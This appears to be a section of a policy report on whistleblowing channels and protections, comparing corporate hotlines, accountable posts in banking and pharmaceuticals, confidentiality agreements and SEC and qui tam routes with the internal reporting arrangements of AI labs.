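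A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected telephone number, a bounced e-mail or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not reply in time. In an earlier draft, Soltes's *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), the limit was two weeks, and one company answered the bribery question a week late, attributing the delay to a problem with its mailbox. In the draft, 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymity. Companies with recent violations or signs of weak financial controls were more likely to do this, though their employees presumably have the most reason to stay anonymous.

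About nine companies in ten answered a stranger promptly. But Soltes measured only their replies, and a company that replies promptly may still investigate badly. He quotes an audit manager at ADT, a maker of security systems, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year and that before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. Seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. Wells Fargo's officers likewise ignored numerous hotline reports about fake customer accounts.

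It is harder to establish whether hotlines prevent anything. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, all customers of the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in settlements and fines. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a post by Stubben and Welch on CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less money paid in settlements.

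One would expect the opposite if reports simply reflected how much was going wrong. Stubben and Welch think that managers use the reports to fix problems before they grow. That is plausible, but the data can't rule out that good management causes both the heavier reporting and the better outcomes. Companies that used hotlines heavily were also more profitable, and companies whose rules make managers hard to remove used them less. The safer conclusion is that a low number of reports is not reassuring. If an AI lab announced that it had received no safety concerns all year, the public would have reason to worry about its reporting channel.

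Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports, workplace safety 8.1%, and accounting, the only subject for which Congress required the channel, 0.7%. In most such cases, somebody has broken a rule and top management has no reason to defend the violation. A hotline is less useful when top management already knows about the problem and has decided to accept it. The two OpenAI employees who warned about the company's security had no trouble reaching top executives, but the executives disagreed with them about how fast to test.

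### Two failures at British banks

In 2004, Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British mortgage lender. His job was to challenge other managers, so nearly everything he said was duty speech. According to his own memorandum, which Kamakura reprinted, he also held two posts that needed the regulator's approval, for compliance and for preventing money laundering. He reported to the finance chief.

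In November 2004 HBOS made him redundant. The next month he told the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, that the bank had dismissed him for doing his job well and that its retail division resisted challenge. He also said that Jo Dawson, whom the bank had chosen as its new group risk director, was unfit for the post. The FSA postponed her approval and wanted an outside firm to investigate, and HBOS hired its own auditor, KPMG, to do so.

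KPMG spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. It found no evidence that Moore had lost his job because he did it too well, and concluded that his poor relationships with senior colleagues were a key factor. KPMG told the FSA that the non-executive directors had criticised him so strongly that the case against him was "largely incontestable". The FSA was satisfied and approved Dawson, and HBOS failed in October 2008.

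The FSA's successors, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviewed the episode in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015). They considered KPMG's inquiry comprehensive but thought appointing the firm was inappropriate even by the standards of the time, because it audited the bank and Moore had once been a KPMG partner. Moore told them he hadn't objected at the outset. A more independent firm might have reached the same conclusion if it had also relied on the opinions of Moore's senior colleagues. A risk officer who challenges executives will often get on badly with some of them, so bad relationships can't show whether he did the job well.

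Angela Smith, who ran financial and operational risk at HBOS, had a similar experience. In March 2005 she told the FSA that senior managers placed little weight on improving risk management in the business and had chosen to under-resource it. FSA staff noted that she had been a candidate for Dawson's job and that this might explain why she "came across so negatively". She left that year, and the FSA did little to follow up. The 2015 review concluded that her concerns should have made supervisors question how far they could rely on the bank's controls.

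Moore's warnings only partly anticipated HBOS's collapse. His complaint to the FSA singled out the retail division, and he said that his relations with the other divisions were good. But from 2008 to 2011 HBOS recorded losses of £6.6 billion on bad retail loans, compared with £21.9 billion on corporate lending and £15.5 billion abroad. He was right that the bank could push aside the people who were supposed to check it. He later told a parliamentary commission, according to City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*, that reporting lines created a conflict of interest because the executives who received warnings were also responsible for growth.

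Barclays had a more elaborate system, and its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to bypass it. In June 2016 a board member received an anonymous letter, supposedly from a shareholder, criticising how the bank had recruited a senior employee and how Staley had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer. A second letter, apparently from an employee, made similar allegations. Staley thought both were malicious. He didn't try to identify the writer of the second because the whistleblowing policy might cover it, but he told the bank's security staff to find out who had written the first.

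Compliance staff advised him to stop, and he did. On 8 July they told him that the recruitment allegations appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and, without checking, told the security staff to resume the search. They got help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author. The board learned of the search in early 2017, after an employee raised a concern about it.

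The PRA and the FCA fined Staley £642,430 in total, after a 30% discount for settling early. Barclays cut his 2016 pay by £500,000, as White and Jones (2018) reported in *Barclays CEO fined $1.5 million for trying to unmask whistleblower*, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. The British regulators found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, according to the bank's statement in Mondo Visione's *Barclays* (2018), and he kept his job. The Bank of England announced that Barclays would have to report to regulators every year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

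The fines may deter other chief executives, but the author stayed anonymous only because the search failed. Such a search would be easier at an AI lab in one respect, because perhaps a dozen people know the result of a particular test on an unreleased model. A precise warning may therefore identify its author even if the web form asks for no name, while a vague one is easy to dismiss.

### Posts with a personal legal duty

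When an employee reports a concern to a hotline, the people who run the company decide what to do about it. The holder of an accountable post, however, has duties that the company can't lawfully override.

The strongest example is the Qualified Person in the EU drug industry. Every manufacturer must have at least one, usually a pharmacist or other scientist with practical experience of testing medicines. A batch cannot be released until the Qualified Person certifies that the company made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The chief executive cannot overrule a refusal. A Qualified Person who certifies carelessly risks suspension and disciplinary proceedings, and in some countries prosecution.

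It is hard to say how much this improves medicines, because every EU manufacturer must have a Qualified Person, so there is no comparison group without one. Qualified Persons can refuse a batch that fails the required tests, but they can miss a danger the tests don't cover. In 2018 regulators learned that some of the blood-pressure drug valsartan contained a probable carcinogen, probably since a Chinese supplier changed its process in 2012. Qualified Persons had certified those tablets for years because the required tests did not look for that impurity.

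In Britain, a bank employee who suspects that money comes from crime reports it to the bank's money-laundering reporting officer, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency. If the officer does so and the bank still wants to make the payment, the officer must withhold permission until the agency consents or seven working days pass without a refusal. A refusal freezes the payment for a further 31 days or more. The officer can therefore hold up a transaction, but not a whole line of business.

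A money laundering reporting officer who fails to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. Regulators can also punish officers for poor supervision. In 2016 the FCA fined Steven Smith, the reporting officer at the British arm of Sonali Bank, £17,900 and banned him from similar roles. British banks and other firms file hundreds of thousands of suspicion reports a year. This suggests that officers take the duty seriously, but it doesn't show that the duty reduces crime. Many of the reports are probably defensive, because an officer risks prison for staying silent and very little for sending a needless report.

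Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force at banks since March 2016, applies the idea to senior managers. Regulators must approve each one, and the bank must set out in writing what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison. The regime was partly a response to cases like HBOS, where the FSA fined only one individual, the head of corporate lending.

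The regime gives managers a reason to refuse dangerous instructions, but no equivalent of the Qualified Person's certificate, so a head of risk who objects can still be overruled. Evidence that the regime works comes mostly from people inside the system. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, a large majority of those surveyed at firms thought the regime had improved behaviour. Punishments have been rare. Staley's case was the first that regulators brought under the regime, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Regulators Fine Barclays’ CEO for Errors of Judgement* (2018).

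Banks must also appoint a whistleblowers' champion, normally a non-executive director, who checks whether the bank's whistleblowing arrangements are independent and effective and reports on them to the board each year. The champion cannot block decisions and does not usually handle individual cases. The requirement took effect three months before Staley received the first letter, so a champion should already have been in place when he ordered the search, but it was compliance staff who told him to stop. The detailed rules did not take effect until that September, so the case is an early and somewhat unfair test of the new system.

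### Who pays and who takes the blame

One objection to all these posts is that the employer pays the holder. Even a Qualified Person has to think about the next pay review before refusing a valuable batch. Moore's case supports the objection, since HBOS removed him in a restructuring even though he held two regulator-approved posts. The FSA could refuse to approve a successor but did not make the bank keep him.

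Lawmakers can reduce this pressure without moving the post outside the company. Germany, for example, forbids banks to dismiss their anti-money-laundering officer without serious cause, both during the officer's time in the post and for a year afterwards. An outside inspector would be more independent but would know less, and someone would still have to pay for the work, as with KPMG's work for HBOS. Keeping the expert inside and making dismissal difficult seems the better compromise, provided the regulator is told of every departure.

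The second objection is that the person who holds the post can be made a scapegoat. After a botched computer migration locked customers of the British bank TSB out of their accounts in 2018, the PRA fined one senior manager, the former chief information officer Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Abarca ran the computer systems, but the whole board had been involved in the decision to go ahead. Penalizing a technical manager personally can make a collective failure look like one person's mistake.

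This objection is more serious when the holder of the post lacked the power to prevent the harm. Punishing a Qualified Person for a false certificate is fair, because the Qualified Person could have refused to sign. It is much less fair to punish a compliance officer who asked for more staff and did not get them. The Senior Managers Regime partly addresses the objection by making chief executives personally accountable too, as it did in Staley's case. An AI law that made a lab's head of safety liable for disasters, but let the chief executive overrule that person, would have the drawbacks of an accountable post without most of the benefits.

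### What AI labs offer their staff

The labs' internal channels come partly from law and partly from their own policies. The table compares the legal minimums with the British rules for banks and the recommendations of Ganz and Koch.

| Source of the channel | Concerns covered | Anonymous? | Route to the board | Replies to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies | Accounting and auditing | Yes | Audit committee sets up the procedure | No deadline |
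| SB 53, large AI developers | Catastrophic danger and breaches of SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly reports to directors | Monthly |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, employers with 50 or more workers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Each country decides | Not required | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within about 3 months |
| British rules for banks | Law-breaking, breaches of the bank's policies, harm to its reputation or finances | Yes | Champion reports every year | No fixed deadline |
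| Ganz and Koch's proposal | Danger to public safety, and breaches of law | Yes | Board runs the channel, ideally with direct access | Monthly |

SB 53 has stricter requirements for replies than the banking rules do, but it gives only covered employees a right to use its channel. It also lets company executives run the channel, while Ganz and Koch want it to be independent of both the executives and the legal team. The legal team's job is to protect the company from claims, including any the employee might later bring.

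The companies' policies go beyond these minimums in places. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and has an anonymous hotline. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI told employees to use that policy to report breaches of the framework as well, which opens the channel to staff outside the safety team.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. The officer had to update the board on substantial cases. The company also promised a separate route to board members for reports about the officer, which on paper kept him from handling complaints about himself. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, so a nervous employee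 might still have preferred to report to an outsider.

Google DeepMind's employees can use Google's general compliance channels, and Meta has similar ones. Both companies direct staff to managers, human resources or compliance departments, and a helpline, and both accept anonymous reports. These ordinary corporate systems are designed for reports of bribery and harassment as much as for reports about dangerous models. Where SB 53 applies, it sets the firmest rules for reports about AI risk.

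| Company | Who receives a safety concern | Anonymous? | Board involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policies of 2024 and 2025) | Managers, company departments or the hotline | Yes | Board safety committee oversees the framework |
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Officer updates the board, with a separate route for reports about the officer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's managers, compliance staff or helpline | Yes | Audit committee for accounting complaints |
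| Meta | Managers, company departments or the helpline | Yes | Audit committee for accounting complaints |

No one has tested the AI labs' internal reporting channels the way Soltes tested corporate hotlines. He could check a hotline from outside because listed companies publish the address. A similar study of AI labs would be cheap, but it wouldn't answer the harder question of what happens to a report that threatens a release date. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 asked for clear internal procedures more than a year after the company had published its policy.

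Employees could also raise concerns with outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent firm check whether a lab follows its own framework, partly by interviewing staff. The paper notes that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from upper management, though others may censor themselves. Anthropic had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The HBOS case suggests that the reviewer should not depend on the lab for other work.

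### Whether anyone at a lab can stop a release

As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law requires a named employee to sign before a lab releases a model, and no safety researcher has a power comparable to the Qualified Person's. The closest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can halt a release. OpenAI agreed to this in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure. Employees can try to persuade the committee to halt a release, but they can't halt one themselves.

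Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the decision about whether a model was safe enough to release. The company wrote that rule and can change it. Homewood and colleagues treat delay as optional even after a review finds that a lab is breaking its framework. Their least demanding version would delay nothing, while the most demanding would delay certain actions until the lab complied in key areas.

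SB 53 may give such internal rules some legal force, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a framework said that no model could be released without the safety officer's approval, releasing one over the officer's objection would break California law, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The publicity would probably matter more than the penalty, since $1 million is trivial for these companies.

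A full equivalent of the Qualified Person would be difficult to create now. A chemist certifies a drug batch against a written specification, but there is no agreed specification for a safe frontier model. A safety officer asked to certify a model as safe would be giving a personal opinion about an uncertain future, and would have good reason either to refuse every model or to sign whatever colleagues considered normal.

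A narrower certificate looks more practical. The officer could certify that the lab had run the tests and installed the security measures it promised in its framework, both of which a competent person can check. The requirement would have to apply before dangerous tests as well as releases, because OpenAI's Hugging Face incident happened during a test, when there was no release to block.

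## Confidentiality agreements, documents and trade secrets

An employee who can't resolve a concern inside the company needs evidence to convince outsiders, and most of that evidence belongs to the employer. Drug companies, banks and AI labs usually make new staff sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep the company's confidential information secret. Some also ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, usually in return for money. An engineer under an NDA may call the company reckless, but without revealing the test results that would prove it. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on published facts.

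The Institute for Law & AI explains that US law generally lets adults sign away whatever rights they choose unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a whistleblower, but an employee can't be sure in advance that they will. Some employees don't know that exceptions exist, and their mistaken belief can keep them quiet as effectively as a valid contract would. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes one who believed that using a government channel would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements. That was probably wrong if the subject was a suspected crime.

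British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and the EU directive prevents workers from signing away their rights under it. The United States has no general rule of this kind, and its best-known narrower rule applies only to securities law.

### The SEC's rule on gag clauses

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and the SEC does not have to show that a clause stopped anyone from reporting.

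The first case, in 2015, concerned the engineering company KBR. It had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign statements warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC (2015) knew of no instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from coming forward, but the company still paid $130,000. It also added a notice that employees could go to federal agencies without asking permission. The original clause would have done harm even if the lawyers had always agreed, because an employee who has to ask permission cannot stay anonymous.

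J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over confidentiality agreements with its clients. From 2020 to 2023, the firm regularly asked retail clients to sign one if it had given them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreements allowed hundreds of clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency on their own initiative, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

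Other companies used subtler terms. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, made some departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). The penalty was $225,000 (Ballard Spahr, 2023). The investment firm Two Sigma made departing employees state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Penalizes Investment Adviser Two Sigma for Impeding Whistleblowing*. Anyone who had filed one had to lie, disclose the complaint or forgo severance pay. In January 2025, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million, but that sum also covered its failure to fix known weaknesses in its investment models (SEC, 2025).

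The SEC has since used the rule much less. Paul Atkins became its chair in April 2025, and its first case under the rule during his tenure did not come until 22 May 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). The shoe retailer Foot Locker had let about 148 departing employees talk to the agency but made them waive any whistleblower award. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) set the penalty at $148,000, about $1,000 for each person. In the year to September, the SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions of all kinds. The law firm Debevoise, quoted in Ervine's *SEC Enforcement* (2026), thinks the current commission may bring fewer of these cases but will keep pursuing clear violations.

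Every company in these cases has settled, as Regulatory Oversight notes, so no court has decided whether the SEC reads its rule correctly. A penalty of $148,000 would not worry a large AI lab. The rule probably works mostly through company lawyers, who can add the approved wording to a contract at no cost. A clause that stopped an employee from telling the Commerce Department about a dangerous model would not break the rule unless it also blocked reports to the SEC.

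### Two drug trials

Rule 21F-17 would not have helped a scientist who wanted to publish the results of a drug study. Two disputes in the 1990s centered on contracts that gave the sponsor control over publication. Both involved hospital or university researchers rather than company employees.

In the late 1980s Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, the best-selling thyroid pill, with three competitors. Synthroid's maker, which became part of Boots, paid about $250,000 for the study, apparently expecting Synthroid to do better. The contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990 she had found all four pills interchangeable. Boots spent years attacking her methods, but the medical journal JAMA accepted her paper. In January 1995, shortly before publication, she withdrew it because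 the company had threatened to sue and the university's lawyers would not defend her.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in 1996. Knoll, which had bought Boots's drug business, then dropped its objections, and JAMA published the study in April 1997. Dong and her co-authors estimated that switching to the other pills could save $356 million a year. Knoll later paid more than $100 million to settle claims by patients, insurers and states.

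Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from patients who need regular blood transfusions. Her 1993 contract with the manufacturer, Apotex, let the company control the release of trial data until a year after the trial ended. By 1996 she believed that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, stopped her trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. The contract for a second trial contained no confidentiality clause, but Apotex's threats covered that trial too.

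Olivieri told the patients. She later concluded that the drug could also damage the liver, and published her findings in 1998. The hospital gave her little support and removed her as head of its programme in January 1999, but backed down within weeks after other scientists protested. In 2001 an independent inquiry and Ontario's medical regulator both cleared her of wrongdoing. Her litigation with Apotex went on for years. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 and the FDA in 2011. Specialists still disagree about how serious its risks are, but the patients had a right to know about a possible danger even if she turned out to be wrong about it.

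The public waited about six years for Dong's results because she obeyed her contract, and Olivieri nearly lost her position after defying hers. Both companies relied mainly on the threat of a lawsuit and did not need a court to enforce their clauses. Editors of leading medical journals announced in 2001 that they would refuse studies whose sponsors could block publication, and since 2007 US law has required companies to post summary results of many trials. A duty to publish is better than protection for individual researchers because it does not depend on anyone's courage. SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, although the developers write the summaries themselves.

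### Trade secrets

Trade secret law, like an NDA, can restrict what employees disclose. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An employee who wrongfully reveals one risks a lawsuit or even prosecution, whatever the contract says.

AI labs have good reasons to guard some of their secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets, almost for free, a model that was very expensive to train. The thief can also remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copy. Drug companies can rely on patents after publishing a formula, but an AI lab depends much more on secrecy and so loses more from a leak.

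These reasons justify strict rules about model weights and, together with the risk of showing others how to make a weapon, about publication. They are weaker grounds for restricting a confidential report to an official, because a tester can describe a failed safety test without handing over the model. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret, and that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers, and fear of prosecution may partly explain why so few have revealed secrets, but the distinction between a finding and the technology behind it seems right.

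The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they confidentially report suspected violations to officials or lawyers. It also lets them include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employer that fails to mention the immunity in its contracts cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee. The immunity matters in California because an exception in section 1102.5 lets employers enforce the confidentiality of trade secrets.

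But the employee has to prove that the immunity applies. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of company documents and said he had given them to his lawyer in order to report wrongdoing. When Unum sued him in 2016, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset, because Loftus had not yet shown what the documents contained or how he meant to use them.

The immunity covers only reports of violations of law. SB 53 protects a tester from dismissal for warning the state Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, but the tester could still face a trade-secret claim over technical details in the warning. The immunity also does not cover disclosures to an outside safety expert, even to report a crime.

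The table applies these rules to an employee of a large lab in California.

| What the employee reveals, and to whom | Can a contract forbid it? | Does trade-secret immunity apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible securities fraud, to the SEC | No | Yes, if in confidence |
| Another suspected violation, to a government agency | Generally not | Yes, if in confidence |
| Catastrophic danger that breaks no law, to the state Attorney General | Not for staff whom SB 53 covers | No |
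| A safety concern, to an outside expert | Usually | No |
| Confidential test results, to a newspaper | Usually | No |

### Documents that workers take with them

Employees who have a right to report something do not have a right to copy all of their employer's files. Mary Cafasso, who worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, copied almost eleven gigabytes of files after learning that her job was ending, and then brought a qui tam suit. The company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and won. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California called her copying "vast and indiscriminate" and said that even if it made an exception for whistleblowers, she would have to show why she reasonably needed the documents for her claim.

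Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank in San Diego, kept copies of documents about conduct that he had reported to regulators. The bank sued him for taking them. In 2017 a federal judge allowed him to argue that public policy protected him, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million against the bank. Courts in such cases generally ask whether the employee already had access to the documents, whether they bear on the suspected violation, and who received them. An auditor who gives regulators files from his own audits is in a strong position, unlike an employee who searches a manager's desk or sends customer records to a friend.

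The EU directive gives workers more protection. A worker who makes a protected report is not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking. The American trade-secret immunity does not excuse unlawful access either.

Companies can also block a whistleblower's access to evidence. In a case that Ballard Spahr describes, most of the SEC's commissioners thought that limiting a whistleblower's access to files broke Rule 21F-17, even though the person had already contacted the agency. That view is awkward for an AI lab, which must be able to cut off access quickly when it suspects theft, because a large download by a whistleblower looks much like one by a spy.

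### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 a dispute arose over gag clauses in OpenAI contracts that almost nobody outside the company had seen. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, they risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause that required them to keep its terms secret "now and forever".

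Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of its value ranged from $1.7 million to nearly $2 million. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he could give his opinions but could not reveal confidential information.

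Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed by the provision and "did not know this was happening". Business Insider reported that Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature. In a court declaration in April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known, according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but the signed documents are evidence against Altman's account regardless of Markov's motives.

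OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit agreement and promised to release people who had already signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Others may have seen no reason to announce it, but *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that anyone OpenAI had not released could not say so.

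In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had already filed. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees give up whistleblower awards. The company says it has since corrected the agreements, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

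If the allegations are accurate, the complaint looks strong by the SEC's own standards. The SEC penalized KBR for requiring permission and Monolith, a private company like OpenAI, for making people waive whistleblower awards. Senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman how often employees had sought permission to contact federal authorities and how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced. AIWI reports no publicly disclosed SEC action on the complaint, but the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have acted privately. Publicity had already made OpenAI change its contracts. The company did so within days, weeks before the letter to the SEC.

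The dispute also affected other labs. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements and would not enforce the old ones. The FLI AI Safety Index rates AI companies partly on whether they explicitly state that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can block safety-related whistleblowing. By January 2026, only Anthropic had received full marks on this measure. OpenAI and Google each scored seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

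### Waivers and forced arbitration in Congress

A company can change its promises, and if it promises not to enforce one clause, it can still write another. Luskin explains that under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, employees could not waive their whistleblower rights through an employment contract or a forced arbitration clause. Even a complete ban on waivers in the Great American AI Act would not help an employee whose NDA covers a danger that breaks no law, because the draft protects only reports of violations.

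An arbitration clause makes an employee take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Hearings are usually closed, so the public may never learn of a safety problem that a retaliation claim might have revealed. Since 2010 Sarbanes-Oxley has let employees take their retaliation claims to court despite such clauses, which now helps staff at Anthropic. California cannot easily do the same for claims under section 1102.5 or SB 53, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally overrides state limits on arbitration. Only Congress can give AI-lab employees the same right to go to court that Sarbanes-Oxley gives people who report fraud at listed companies.

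A ban on waivers would not have made all of OpenAI's exit agreement illegal. The ban would protect only the reports that Grassley's bill covers, so a lab could still offer departing employees money never to criticise it in public.

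## Taking the concern to a regulator or a court

Employees who get nowhere inside the company can go to a regulator or a court. In the United States, drug and bank workers have mostly done this by sending tips to agencies such as the SEC or by filing qui tam suits. An agency decides for itself whether to act on a tip, while a qui tam suit starts a court case at once and requires the government to investigate the allegations.

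### A tip to the SEC

A tipster fills in an online form or its paper version, Form TCR, and declares under penalty of perjury that the contents are true. The tip can concern a violation that has happened or is about to happen. The tipster does not have to work for the company or to have complained there first. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a tip is more likely to reach an investigator if it names the people involved, describes particular transactions or points to documents that are not public.

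People can tip the SEC anonymously, but those who want a reward must do so through a lawyer, who submits the form and keeps a copy signed by the client. The SEC will not release a tipster's name under freedom-of-information law, but it doesn't promise complete secrecy because it may have to produce documents in court that reveal the source. Investigators also base questions on the tip, and a manager who hears them may guess who sent it.

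Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence examine each tip and send those that deserve more work to investigators in a regional office, a specialist unit or headquarters. If the SEC is already investigating the company, the tip goes to the team on that case. A tip can also prompt an inspection of a regulated firm or a review of a company's filings. Investigators can subpoena documents and witnesses, and if they find a violation, the SEC can settle with the company or take it to court.

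The tipster may hear nothing during all this, because the SEC generally won't say whether it has opened an investigation. A tipster who hears nothing can't tell whether the investigation is slow or the staff set the tip aside on the first day.

In the year to September 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips, compared with about 24,980 the year before. Both numbers are misleading. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes some 12,000 of the 2025 tips to just two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the previous year. Without them, the total rose from roughly 11,000 to roughly 15,000. (The law firm Phillips & Cohen gives a figure of 53,753 for 2025, which seems to include ordinary complaints and referrals from other bodies.)

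The SEC rewarded 47 people in fiscal 2024 and 48 in fiscal 2025. It made 65 awards in fiscal 2026, as Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Even excluding the two prolific senders' tips, the SEC makes fewer than one award for every 200 tips it receives. This ratio understates how useful tips are, since the SEC pays only when a case produces sanctions above $1 million, and usually years after the tip. But the agency can pursue only a small fraction of its tips. The SEC says that 113 of the 348 enforcement actions it brought in fiscal 2026 were follow-up proceedings, mostly against people whom a court had already convicted or restrained. The other 235 were new cases, many of which probably didn't start with a whistleblower.

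### A qui tam suit

A relator sues under the False Claims Act, so the case has to be about government money. The relator's lawyer files the complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the company learns of it, and gives the government a copy with the supporting evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days. Judges can extend it for good cause and often do so for years. Government lawyers use the time to interview the relator, demand documents from the company and decide whether to join the suit.

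If the government joins the suit, its lawyers run the case and the relator helps them. If it declines, the relator can continue alone but must find lawyers willing to finance a long case against a large company. Most successful suits end in a settlement. A company that loses at trial owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim, and the relator receives a share. The complaint normally becomes public eventually with the relator's name on it, so this route suits people who have already left the company better than those who hope to stay.

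Even after declining to join a qui tam suit, the government can later end it. Brook Jackson started work in September 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Within about two weeks she told her supervisors, and then the FDA, that the sites were not following the rules. Ventavia fired her on the day she contacted the FDA, saying she was not a "good fit". She filed a qui tam suit in January 2021 and later alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data.

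The government declined to join Jackson's suit against Ventavia Research Group and later asked the court to dismiss it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden the FDA with demands for evidence. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. Judge Don Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that relators may bring these suits, but "the claims remain the Government's to control".

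The government may have been right about the merits, but Jackson's allegations never went to trial. A government that relied on an AI lab's models could use the same power to end a suit about their safety.

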